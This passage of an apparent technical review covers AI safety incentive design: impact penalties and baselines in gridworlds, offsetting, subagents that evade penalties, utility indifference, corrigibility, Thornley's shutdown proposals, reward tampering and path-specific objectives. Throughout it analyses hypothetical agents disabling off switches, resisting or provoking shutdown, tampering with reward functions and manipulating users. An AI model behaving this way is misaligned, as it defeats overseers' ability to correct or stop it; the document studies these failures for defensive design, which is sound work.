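$V_r(s)$ is the most reward the agent could get from state $s$ under reward function $r$. Because the formula uses an absolute difference, it also penalises the agent for becoming more able to achieve these other goals. This affected the results when Krakovna and colleagues tested agents with an off switch, using the inaction baseline. Agents penalised only for losing options disabled the switch, whereas agents penalised for gains as well left it alone. But a penalty on gains can also prevent the agent from improving anything.

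Both measures work better for objects such as vases than for opinions. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that they protect the agent's own options, not other people's. A recommender that can move a user's opinion in either direction loses no options by moving it, so relative reachability with $\gamma_r=1$ would not penalise that manipulation. A designer who wants to protect opinions would have to measure the opinion directly, as in the ten-step example, or give extra weight to the states that matter.

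Even a direct measure of the size of an impact can mislead. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. This gives the controller a reason to choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more harmless waste. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that a useful measure of impact probably has to include some information about what people value.

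### The Sushi and Vase gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of these baselines and measures in small grid worlds. They also included unreachability, which depends only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state. In Sushi, the conveyor-belt restaurant, only relative reachability and attainable utility with the starting-state baseline caused interference. With either inaction baseline, every measure produced nearly ideal behaviour, because the person also eats the dish if the agent does nothing.

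The Vase environment tests for offsetting. A vase is moving along a belt and will break when it falls off the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and should then leave it alone for the rest of the 20 steps. An agent that offsets collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Interference with relative reachability and attainable utility | No offsetting |
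| Inaction | No interference | Offsetting with most versions of the measures |
| Stepwise inaction | No interference | No offsetting |

In the inaction baseline, the vase is already broken by the time of the comparison. After rescuing the vase, the agent would need a few steps to break it, so a discounted measure treats states with a broken vase as slightly harder to reach than they are from the baseline. The agent therefore receives a small penalty at every step until it offsets the rescue by putting the vase back. Without discounting, a measure that counts only losses gives no penalty to offset, since the agent could still break the vase eventually. Measures that also counted gains always led to offsetting, because an intact vase gives the agent new options. Discounted attainable utility counting only losses sometimes avoided offsetting, probably because training had not fully converged.

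These are early results from toy worlds. The agents stored their estimates in tables and had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. Even agents with no penalty mostly behaved well in Sushi and scored 0.98 in Vase, so these two tests mainly show which penalties introduce new faults. Krakovna told AXRP that the first version of Vase let the agent collect the reward repeatedly by putting the vase back and rescuing it again. She fixed this by changing the layout so that the agent could not catch up with the vase. By then she blamed the offsetting partly on a badly designed reward, which was given for rescuing the vase rather than for the vase being intact.

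Wainwright and Eckersley thought in 2019 that both measures needed more work before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility with a stepwise comparison in SafeLife, which has billions of possible states. They used a single auxiliary reward function, which a neural network produced after random exploration. On levels with spawners, the agent earned 111% as much reward as an unpenalised agent and caused 39% as many side effects. An agent penalised for differences from the starting state usually earned no reward on those levels.

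On three kinds of level without spawners, the attainable-utility agent caused about 28%, 63% and 75% of the unpenalised agent's side effects. The starting-state penalty reduced side effects about as much on the first kind and more on the other two, though its agents earned less reward. This fits the earlier finding that the starting state is an adequate baseline when only the agent causes change. The side-effect score counts damage to green patterns, so it does not measure whether any agent tried to hold back the yellow cells that spawners create. Raising the penalty's weight to 0.5 made the attainable-utility agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving, because almost anything useful an agent does changes its options.

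Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply the approach to language-model agents, penalising departures from a cautious default action and adjusting the penalty's weight as the agent works. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly subtracts a penalty for harm relative to a reference action. Side effects are still common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) warns that a completed task may reassure users and keep them from noticing such damage. Both benchmarks measure harm that an agent does, but they don't measure whether it blocks changes that other people are making.

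### Filtering future tasks through a default policy

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. For example, if someone may want flowers in the vase tomorrow, it matters whether the agent breaks it today. They therefore add a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, where each task is to reach some goal state. By itself, this reward causes interference. If a person eats the sushi, every future task involving it becomes impossible, so the agent has a reason to take it away first.

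To prevent this, they filter the tasks through a baseline policy, such as doing nothing:

1. After some number of steps on the current task, the agent is in a certain state. A simulation of the baseline policy for the same number of steps leads to a reference state.
2. The method draws a possible future task at random.
3. It imagines two agents pursuing that task as well as they can, one from the actual state and one from the reference state.
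4. The real agent earns the extra reward only when both imagined agents have reached the goal. If one arrives first, it waits for the other.

If the person eats the sushi under the baseline policy, the reference agent can never complete a task involving it. The real agent then earns nothing for such a task even if it saves the sushi, so it has no reason to save it.

The paper also defines an interference incentive, which exists if some policy earns more than the baseline policy when the agent receives only the extra reward and no task reward. In a deterministic world, the filter rules this out. If the real agent's state is $n$ steps from the goal and the reference state is $n'$ steps from it, the task is worth $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. This can never exceed $\gamma^{n'}$, which the agent gets by following the baseline policy. In this setting, the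 method gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

In the Sushi test, the unfiltered agent interfered once per episode and the filtered agent never did. When Krakovna and colleagues replaced the exact calculation with a neural network, the unfiltered agent interfered 0.64 times per episode and the filtered agent 0.05 times. The network also made the method less reliable at avoiding side effects in their other tests, with or without the filter.

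The proof does not extend to worlds with chance events. Krakovna gave AXRP the example of a person who has a 10% chance of coming in and eating the sushi. The agent should not take the sushi away if the person comes, and should not destroy it if they don't. Averaging over both possibilities does not capture this. The penalty in the ten-step example has the same gap because it compares only overall probabilities. An agent that kept the person out and then destroyed the sushi itself a tenth of the time would match the baseline perfectly. Krakovna suggested comparing the agent's actions with what would have happened given the same random events. A simulator can replay those events, but she did not know how to do this in the real world.

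### Delayed effects

A simple stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. When it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in that step. Designers therefore add inaction rollouts, which predict what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on. They compare a prediction that includes the latest action with one that leaves it out, so the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it lets go.

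Rollouts still give the agent no reason to prevent harm it has already set in motion. In an example from the future-task paper, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not change that penalty. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the baseline. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) describes a worse case. A car accelerates and will keep moving unless it brakes, and a pedestrian is crossing at a red light further on. The agent is penalised for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, and braking would probably add to the penalty.

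Closing the door and braking are both desirable forms of offsetting. Krakovna first preferred the stepwise baseline because it removed offsetting, but these cases changed her mind. An agent should undo effects that were only a means to its task, such as the open door, but not effects that were the purpose of the task, such as the rescued vase. She now prefers inaction from the start as the baseline, combined with a task reward designed so that the agent gains nothing by undoing the task. In Vase, the agent could earn a reward at every step that the vase is intact. Another option is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward.

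Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm while the task stays done. Many tasks have no clear point of completion. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna for AXRP, added that nobody could list all the good consequences of a cure for cancer in a reward function, and an agent might offset whatever the list left out. Krakovna agreed that this was unsolved. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal diagram to protect the effects of reaching the goal while letting the agent offset everything else, though this requires a task with a definite goal.

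The rollouts are also flawed, because they assume that the agent does nothing after its latest action. Lindner and colleagues note that when an agent jumps, the penalty is calculated without the actions it would take to land.

### Effects that pass through people

A designer also has to decide whether people's reactions to the agent count as its effects. If the penalty includes them, the agent has a reason to keep people doing whatever they would have done without it. Turner considered a penalty that repeatedly compares what follows if the agent acts with what follows if it stops, and leaves out what people then choose to do. This prevents clinginess, since other people's choices no longer add to the penalty, but it lets the agent avoid the penalty by getting people to do things for it. Turner could not find a value-free way to distinguish forcing someone at gunpoint to break a vase from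 doing something after which a person decides to break one.

Krakovna replied that the choice of baseline creates a somewhat different trade-off. A stepwise comparison avoids offsetting but lets the agent act through people, because by the time they react, their reaction is part of the baseline. A comparison with inaction from the start counts their reaction as a departure, but gives the agent a reason to offset. For example, if an agent deflects an asteroid that would have killed everyone, everything people do afterwards is a departure from what would have happened. She wondered whether combining the two baselines would avoid both problems, but did not propose a way to do it.

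This choice is especially awkward for a recommender. A vase can break without anyone deciding to break it, but a change of opinion is itself a person's reaction to what they have read. A penalty that excluded human reactions would miss manipulation of opinions, while one that included them would also penalise the recommender when a good argument persuaded a user.

### Lowering the penalty by giving up options

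Armstrong found another way for an agent to reduce a penalty of this kind. In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, he calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices. In his gridworld, a robot is rewarded for reaching a blue button and penalised for changes in its ability to reach a red button, though it gets no reward for going there. It starts 7 squares from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within 3 squares of the red one, so the robot's ability to reach the red button rises and then falls, and it is penalised for both changes. A detour that avoids these changes takes 46 steps.

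Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for more than 30 turns. It is penalised once for losing quick access to the red button and can then take the direct route with no further penalty. If the red button has value $p$, the discount factor is 0.9 and the penalty has a weight of 1, taking the direct route without blocking incurs a total penalty of about $0.50p$, while blocking first incurs about $0.45p$. The robot therefore gives up an ability that it was never going to use. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, blocking would incur the larger penalty.

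*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* generalises the point to any penalty that depends on what the agent could do. The agent can reduce such a penalty by restricting its own abilities. In one example, the robot builds a second robot, programmed to do nothing for two turns and then act freely. Building it does not change the first robot's ability to reach the red button, so there is no penalty. The first robot then does nothing from that point on, which keeps the penalty at zero under a stepwise baseline, whatever the second robot does. The post concludes that this undermines attainable utility more than relative reachability, because attainable utility was meant to limit the agent's power.

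According to *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, the time-inconsistency comes from defining the penalty by the best policies the agent could follow. Penalties that aren't defined this way are roughly time-consistent. This includes the penalty in the ten-step example, which depends on how often the opinion actually flips. If the recommender built a second recommender to push the opinion, the resulting flips would also count.

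### What counts as doing nothing

In a gridworld, the designer can include an action that has no effect. Krakovna said on AXRP that doing nothing is not so well defined outside gridworlds. Armstrong and Levinstein treat it as never having switched the system on, but Turner pointed out that people might then have built a different system, whose effects would become part of the baseline.

Inaction can also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues observe that an agent driving on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. This is a particular problem for the stepwise baseline, which makes a crash the default at every moment of the journey. Krakovna and colleagues add that on a winding road such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but a designer would need a different default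 for every task. In a comment on Krakovna's post, Turner suggests training a less capable policy to serve as the default, so that the default represents what normally happens.

Krakovna and colleagues stress that a baseline policy represents what happens by default, which need not be safe or good. The baseline is meant to keep the agent from being penalised for events it did not cause. For a recommender, however, the default might be an empty page, posts in chronological order or last month's algorithm, and users' opinions may develop differently under each. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching X users from a chronological feed to the platform's algorithm shifted some of their political views. If the designer used the chronological feed as the default, the agent would be penalised for that shift. If the designer used the existing algorithm, the same shift would count as natural change,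 and the agent would be penalised for undoing it.

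## Compensating the agent so that it neither seeks nor resists a change

A designer can avoid choosing a default by compensating the agent instead. When the variable changes, the designer adds to the agent's reward the amount it expected before the change minus the amount it expects afterwards. Under this method, which researchers call indifference, the agent neither gains nor loses from the change, so it has no reason to cause or prevent it.

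Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, gives a general formula. Suppose an agent has reward function $R_0$ and follows policy $\pi_0$, and its designers want to move it to $R_1$ and $\pi_1$. They pay it

$$V(R_0\mid\pi_0)-V(R_1\mid\pi_1)$$

where $V$ is the agent's own estimate of the reward it will collect under a given reward function and policy. The payment is negative if the agent would benefit from the change. In the ten-step example, compensation means deducting 2 for each step that ends with the opinion flipped, the one penalty at which the recommender was indifferent. For a user worth 4 more per step the deduction would be 4, and for a user worth 6 less it would become a payment of 6. Compensation therefore adjusts to each user, provided that someone can work out what the agent stands to gain.

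### An off switch

Suppose an agent expects a total reward of 10 if it keeps running and 2 if people switch it off. The formula gives the agent an extra reward of 8 if it is switched off, which makes both outcomes worth 10.

Fixed compensation works only if it is close to 8. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that people will press the switch. The agent can give up 1 unit of reward to distract them, which lowers the chance to 0.2, or to provoke them, which raises it to 0.8. If the compensation is $k$, the agent gains $0.3(8-k)-1$ by distracting them and $0.3(k-8)-1$ by provoking them. It therefore resists shutdown if $k$ is below about 4.7 and seeks shutdown if $k$ is above about 11.3. If either action reduces its reward by only 0.1, the range in which it does neither shrinks to between about 7.7 and 8.3.

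Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, prove in a more general model that if an agent can give up some reward to change the likelihood of shutdown, it will do so to make shutdown less likely whenever the payoff for shutdown is low enough, and more likely whenever the payoff is high enough. Too high a payoff may be the more dangerous mistake, because an agent that can't reach its own shutdown switch might deliberately cause harm so that people press it.

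*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) nevertheless defends building agents that want to be shut down. If such an agent found a way to escape human control, it would use that to switch itself off, which would also warn people of what it could do. The paper also argues that the worry about manipulation is not so serious.

Fixed compensation that is right at first can also become wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that wins the lottery. If the value of running rises from 10 to 30, compensation of 8 leaves the agent 20 worse off when people switch it off, so it has a strong reason to stop them. If the value of running falls to 1, the agent gains 9 by being switched off. Someone has to recalculate the compensation whenever the agent's prospects change.

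### From a detonator to a shutdown button

The idea began with *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system if it turns against people. A capable system would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted the system to be indifferent to whether the explosives went off, without anyone having to understand its goals or define what turning against people means.

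His method uses a chance event $X$, such as a quantum measurement, with outcomes 0 and 1. It groups together all the possible worlds $\omega$ that have the same history up to that event. Within each group, $E_1$ contains the worlds where $X=1$ and $E_0$ those where $X=0$. If $u$ is the system's original utility and $U$ is its average over a set of worlds, the new utility in the worlds where $X=1$ is

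$$v(\omega)=u(\omega)-U(E_1)+U(E_0)$$

Both outcomes now have the same average utility, so the system's decisions before the event do not depend on how likely each outcome is. The designers can then make $X=1$ very likely and have it set off the explosives. A system that decided to rebel would probably leave the explosives alone, because disarming them would complicate its plan without raising its average utility.

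Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, apply this to a shutdown button. They call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They reject penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because the agent would still have a reason to look for methods the penalties don't cover. They compare such penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread.

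In their model, the agent takes an action $a_1$, sees whether the programmers press the button, and then acts again. It receives utility $U_N$ if they don't press the button. If they do, it receives $U_S$, which rewards shutting down, plus a correcting term:

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{not pressed};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{pressed};a_1]$$

In the off-switch example, the compensation is $10-2=8$. It depends on $a_1$, so it changes with the agent's prospects, and a lottery win raises it too. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it will not give up any normal utility just to change the chance of a press. Until someone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly like one with utility $U_N$ that is certain nobody will.

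### When the variable is the agent's own reward function

Some agents need no compensation, such as the "off-policy" learners in Armstrong's 2017 post, which estimate the value of one policy while following another. Interrupting such an agent changes what it does but not its reward function or its value estimates, so the two terms in the formula are equal and the compensation is zero.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies a similar way of planning when the variable is the agent's reward function. In its gridworld, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but they mistakenly installed a reward function that rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent that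 learns to maximise the reward it receives will change the function so that both rocks and diamonds bring reward, then collect both.

Everitt and colleagues remove the reason for this by having the agent judge every imagined future by its present reward function, a method they credit to Schmidhuber. At time $k$, the agent maximises $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world at a later time $t$ and $\Theta_k$ is the present reward function. If the function rewards only rocks, rewriting it to reward diamonds as well does not put any more rocks in the goal area. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested this in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, using a version of the gridworld where the function rewards diamonds from the start and rocks are more plentiful. The ordinary agent tampered with the function and collected more reward, while the agent using its present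 function was much better at collecting diamonds.

The method does not specify how the agent predicts its own later behaviour. Suppose the agent can deliver one rock per step for ten steps and would pass the user after the third. Going round the user takes one step, leaving time for nine rocks.

- An agent that foresees the correction expects to deliver three rocks and then switch to diamonds. Its present function counts only rocks, so passing the user is worth 3 and going round is worth 9. It avoids the user.
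- An agent that plans as if no correction could affect its behaviour expects ten rocks if it passes the user and nine if it goes round. It passes the user, who corrects the function, and it then collects diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues' gridworld gives the same result. The agent that foresees the correction freezes its reward function by avoiding both the user and the tiles, and it gathers rocks. The agent that ignores the correction does not avoid the user, leaves the tiles alone, and gathers diamonds as intended. An extra reward of 7 for accepting the correction would also solve the problem, because passing the user would then be worth 10. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the same conflict between following present values and learning new ones, and also proposes an indifferent agent as a solution.

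An agent that ignores future corrections has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents, and it may spend several steps bringing in rocks that it will later clear away to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice of design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function or to let the user change it.

The result also assumes that the function affects only the agent's own behaviour. If others can read the function, the agent might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. The result also assumes that the agent's reward depends on the state of the world and not on what the function later becomes.

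Other designs let the agent plan for corrections without resisting them. An agent can treat what the user tells it as evidence about the reward function the user intended. This gives it a reason to seek out the user, but it might do so by forceful interrogation. It may also disregard a correction that it wrongly judges uninformative. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that uses the reward function that would have resulted from a fixed, safe policy. This approach is related to path-specific objectives.

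### Broken switches and managed news

Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets three requirements for a switch: the agent should want to preserve it, should not want to prevent people from pressing it, and should not want to cause them to press it. Compensation addresses only the last two. Suppose the cable to the off switch comes loose, and the agent could mend it by giving up 0.01 of its reward. The agent gets 10 if it leaves the cable loose, because it keeps running, and 9.99 if it mends the cable, whether or not people then switch it off. It therefore leaves the switch broken, and if reporting the fault takes any effort, it doesn't report it either. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair broken safety measures, or at least to tell its programmers about them.

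One example is an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It will not spend even a moment making the machines respond to a shutdown command. A large penalty for machines that fail to stop would not help, because the correcting term would cancel it. If the penalty reduced the value of being switched off from 2 to −100, the correcting term would rise from 8 to 110.

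The same problem affects opinions. A recommender compensated for every change in a user's opinion has no reason to drop a friend's messages to preserve that opinion, but it would still drop them if that saved it any effort.

The payment also depends on value estimates, which the agent may be able to influence. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. It can instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10. The payment raises the value of a press to 10 as well, so the agent expects 10 either way and builds the arm.

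Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", because the agent acts as if promising to press the button after bad luck could prevent the bad luck. The behaviour could be more harmful if the agent expected people to shut it down after good news, because it would then have a reason to change those people. Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating the expectation might solve this. They are less hopeful about the broken switch, because an agent that behaves as if nobody will press the button has no reason to keep it working.

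Even without manipulation, compensation can fail if the designers and the agent have different estimates. If the designers base the compensation on an estimate of 10 while the agent expects 14 from running, the agent still has 4 to gain by resisting. Using the agent's own estimate removes the mismatch, but the designers may be unable to check that estimate. Armstrong noted in 2010 that the formula would also fail if the agent became certain that $X=0$ was impossible, because calculating its average utility would mean dividing zero by zero. He also warned that an agent able to redesign itself might not stay indifferent, for example if another agent threatened to destroy indifferent agents.

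### Replacing a tie with a gap

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent shutdown, even when they must give up something they value to do so. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, traces the difficulty to the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete. An agent with complete preferences lacks a preference between two options only when they are exactly tied, so the slightest improvement to either one breaks the tie. In the off-switch example, compensation of 8 produces a tie but 7.9 does not.

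An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between two options even after one of them is improved. In Thornley's example, someone has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. They prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, but still have no preference between mint with chips and pistachio. Numerical scores can't represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same score as both mint flavours, whose scores must differ.

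Thornley had already proposed training agents to have such preferences in a second 2024 paper, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*. The agent may have preferences between possible courses of its operation that last equally long, but not between courses of different lengths. In Thornley's terms, lacking a preference means choosing at random. Thornley argues that a competent agent would still not resist shutdown half the time, because it is never certain how long it will run. Allowing shutdown and resisting it both leave some chance of every length.

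Given further conditions on the agent's choices, Thornley proves that it chooses option $X$ over option $Y$ whenever

$$\sum_l u_l(X_l)>\sum_l u_l(Y_l)$$

Here $X_l$ is what the agent expects from $X$ if it runs for length $l$, and $u_l$ is the utility it gives to outcomes of that length. An ordinary agent would multiply each utility by the probability of running that long. Thornley's agent leaves out those probabilities, so it gains nothing by changing them. He illustrates this with an agent that cares only about making paperclips and can give up one paperclip to resist shutdown:

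| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down later | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's agent compares 1 with 0 and 3 with 2, and allows shutdown even though its goal is bad. Thornley therefore offers the proposal as a third line of defence, in case attempts to give an agent the right goals and attempts to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown have both failed.

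To train such agents, designers place them repeatedly in environments that look the same and give less reward for repeating a length. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, multiply the ordinary reward by $\delta^{\,a-(i-1)/k}$, where $i$ is the current round, $a$ is how often the agent has already chosen this length, $k$ is the number of lengths available and $\delta$ is a constant below 1. With two lengths and $\delta=0.9$, repeating the first round's choice in the second multiplies the reward by about 0.95, while switching multiplies it by about 1.05. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate deliberately and learns to choose at random.

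Cullen and colleagues scored agents on how evenly they chose between lengths and on what share of the available reward they collected at the chosen length. On gridworlds not used in training, their reinforcement-learning agents scored between 0.74 and 0.77 out of 1 on both measures. A language model choosing between written options scored 0.96 for evenness and 1.0 for reward. These results show that the training produces random choice in new cases. Whether the agents would also allow shutdown in richer settings depends on Thornley's further conditions.

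### Which objections this meets

If an agent's preferences are incomplete, nobody has to calculate a payment that makes a long run and a short one equally valuable to it. The agent still has no preference between them if the value of running rises from 10 to 30.

They also partly correct the indifferent agent's habit of planning as if it will never be shut down. Thornley notes that such an agent will make long-term investments even when it is very likely to be shut down before they pay off. His own agent takes early shutdown into account, and designers can set during training how much weight it gives to each length. But these weights stay the same when the real chance of shutdown changes.

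A broken shutdown switch remains a problem. Thornley faults Armstrong's agents partly because they have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to shutdown commands. His own agent can care about what happens when it is shut down early, so it could have a reason to make heavy machinery stop safely. However, mending a loose cable only makes early shutdown more likely, and his agent will not give anything up for that. Thornley aims only for agents that don't resist shutdown and leaves aside the wider requirement that they repair safety measures.

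Thornley also concedes that his agents may manage the news. For example, an agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown only if a coin toss indicates that earnings will be high. Building the robot raises the agent's total from 4.5 to 5.3 if it requires giving up no reward. If it requires giving up 1 unit, the total falls to 3.3 and the agent doesn't build it. He expects such schemes to require giving up significant reward in practice, but this depends on what the agent can do.

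Ignoring the chance of shutdown also makes the agent reckless. Thornley imagines an agent that can earn a user \$1 by working or \$2 by stealing. Stealing raises the chance of shutdown from 1% to 99%, and shutdown would stop it from earning another \$100. The agent steals, because stealing earns more whether or not it is shut down. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it to avoid theft, since it will not resist.

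Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that training an agent to choose evenly between game lengths makes it perform worse. In his gridworld, the game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. The trained agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the number of coins collected would be a more natural measure of usefulness, but an agent that maximised coins would have to prefer longer games.

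Thorstad also doubts that this sacrifice is always necessary. An agent that cared about people's wishes could take a request to shut down as evidence that continuing would do harm, and would then want to comply. It is reasonable to hope for this when training has gone well, but Thornley's proposal is meant for cases where it hasn't.

Another objection is that incomplete preferences may not last. A series of trades can lead some agents with such preferences to pay for something they could have had for free, which might give them a reason to complete their preferences. Thornley answers that an agent can avoid these losses by making a plan and keeping to it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* rejects an argument by John Wentworth and David Lorell that incomplete preferences make agents follow strategies that are strictly worse than other available ones.

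An agent can also obstruct shutdown without having any reason to. Thornley describes an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that site is the most convenient. He recommends providing several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

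## Counting only the reward that does not pass through the variable

A compensating reward cancels whatever the agent gains when a variable changes. A designer can instead have the agent leave that gain out when it compares its options. A recommender would then count the clicks a post gets because it suits the user, but not the extra clicks it gets by changing the user's opinion. The designer needs a way to separate these two ways a post leads to clicks.

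### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are its rewards and circles are everything else. Arrows into a decision, often dotted, instead show what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows can't form a loop, so a variable that changes over time has a separate node for each step.

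*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects students' test results both directly and through attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but the decision does not affect illness, so the causal diagram has no arrow from the decision to illness.

To calculate with the diagram, we add a rule for every variable except the decision. Each rule determines a variable's value from the variables with arrows into it and a random input, which stands for everything the diagram leaves out. Setting a variable by hand, written $do(X=x)$, means replacing its rule with the fixed value $x$ and keeping the other rules. This differs from observing that $X=x$. For example, seeing a half-empty lecture hall is evidence that many students are ill, but a lecturer who locks half the students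 out learns nothing about illness from the empty seats.

We can also use the rules to work out how well the students would do if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. Comparing this with the results of an ordinary offline lecture isolates the effect that runs through attendance.

### The test for an incentive

*Agent Incentives* defines the instrumental control incentive with the same construction. Write $U$ for the agent's total reward and $X_d$ for the value that a variable $X$ would take if the agent chose $d$. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is a decision $d$ for which

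$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U_{X_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}\big]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U\mid \mathbf{pa}\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{pa}$ is what the agent knows when it decides. The right side is the reward the agent expects, and the left side is the reward it would expect if $X$ alone behaved as though the agent had chosen $d$.

The recommender in the ten-step example meets this condition, because pushing earns it 49 but would earn it only about 37.3 if the opinion developed as though the recommender had served the user.

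A designer can often rule out such an incentive from the diagram alone. *Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive over $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a reward. If no path leads from the decision to $X$, then $X_d$ is the same for every $d$. If no path leads from $X$ to a reward, changing $X$ does not change the reward. In both cases the two sides of the definition are equal, so there is no incentive. If a full path exists, one can always choose rules that create the incentive, for instance by making each variable on the path copy the one before it.

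An arrow means that one variable may affect another, but the actual effect could be zero. As Everitt and colleagues point out, a diagram can therefore show that an incentive is absent but never that one is present. It also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

The answer can also depend on how the diagram is drawn, even when the program's behaviour is the same. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, considers a program that estimates the reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram treats the whole program as an agent seeking reward, a path runs from its action through the next state of the world to the reward, so the test allows an incentive over that state. If the diagram treats only the last component as the agent, with the estimate as its goal, the next state is no longer on the path, so the test rules that incentive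 out.

### From the test to an objective

The recommender's diagram contains a path from posts through opinions to clicks. A designer can't stop posts from affecting opinions, or opinions from affecting clicks, but can change the calculation that the agent uses to choose. Farquhar and colleagues call the result a path-specific objective. It builds on a measure of causal effect along chosen routes, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 2001. At each decision, the procedure is as follows:

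1. Divide the state into a robust part $S$, for which an ordinary reward is adequate, and a delicate part $Z$.
2. Choose a default action $\bar a$, and assume some policy $\pi$ for the later steps.
3. Predict how the delicate part would develop after the default action.
4. For each available action $a$, calculate the total reward with that prediction in place of the delicate part, while the robust part responds to $a$ as usual.
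5. Take the action with the highest total.

The prediction must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being considered. The robust part can still depend on the delicate part, so a recommender plans for a user who has the predicted opinions.

Proposition 1 of Farquhar and colleagues applies to any problem in which the state divides in this way. It holds that an agent with this objective has no instrumental control incentive over the delicate state at any later step. It also holds that the objective equals, apart from a constant,

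$$U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

which is the total reward when the agent takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$, but the delicate state develops as it would have after $\bar a$.

The proof removes the diagram's arrows to later delicate states from both the agent's actions and robust states. If it removed only the arrows from actions, a post could still affect the user's opinion indirectly, for example by keeping the user on the site for longer. With both removed, no directed path leads from the action to any delicate state, so the graphical test rules out the incentive.

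The formula follows from how Pearl's measure treats removed arrows. The new action takes effect along the arrows that remain, while the removed arrows carry the values they would have had under the default action. No route from the action to the delicate state remains, so that state takes its default values. Strictly, the measure is the difference between this reward and the reward under the default action, but the default reward is the same whichever action the agent is considering, so subtracting it doesn't change the choice.

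### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues give numbers for their example of an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The delicate state is the position of a person standing on the short path beside the river.

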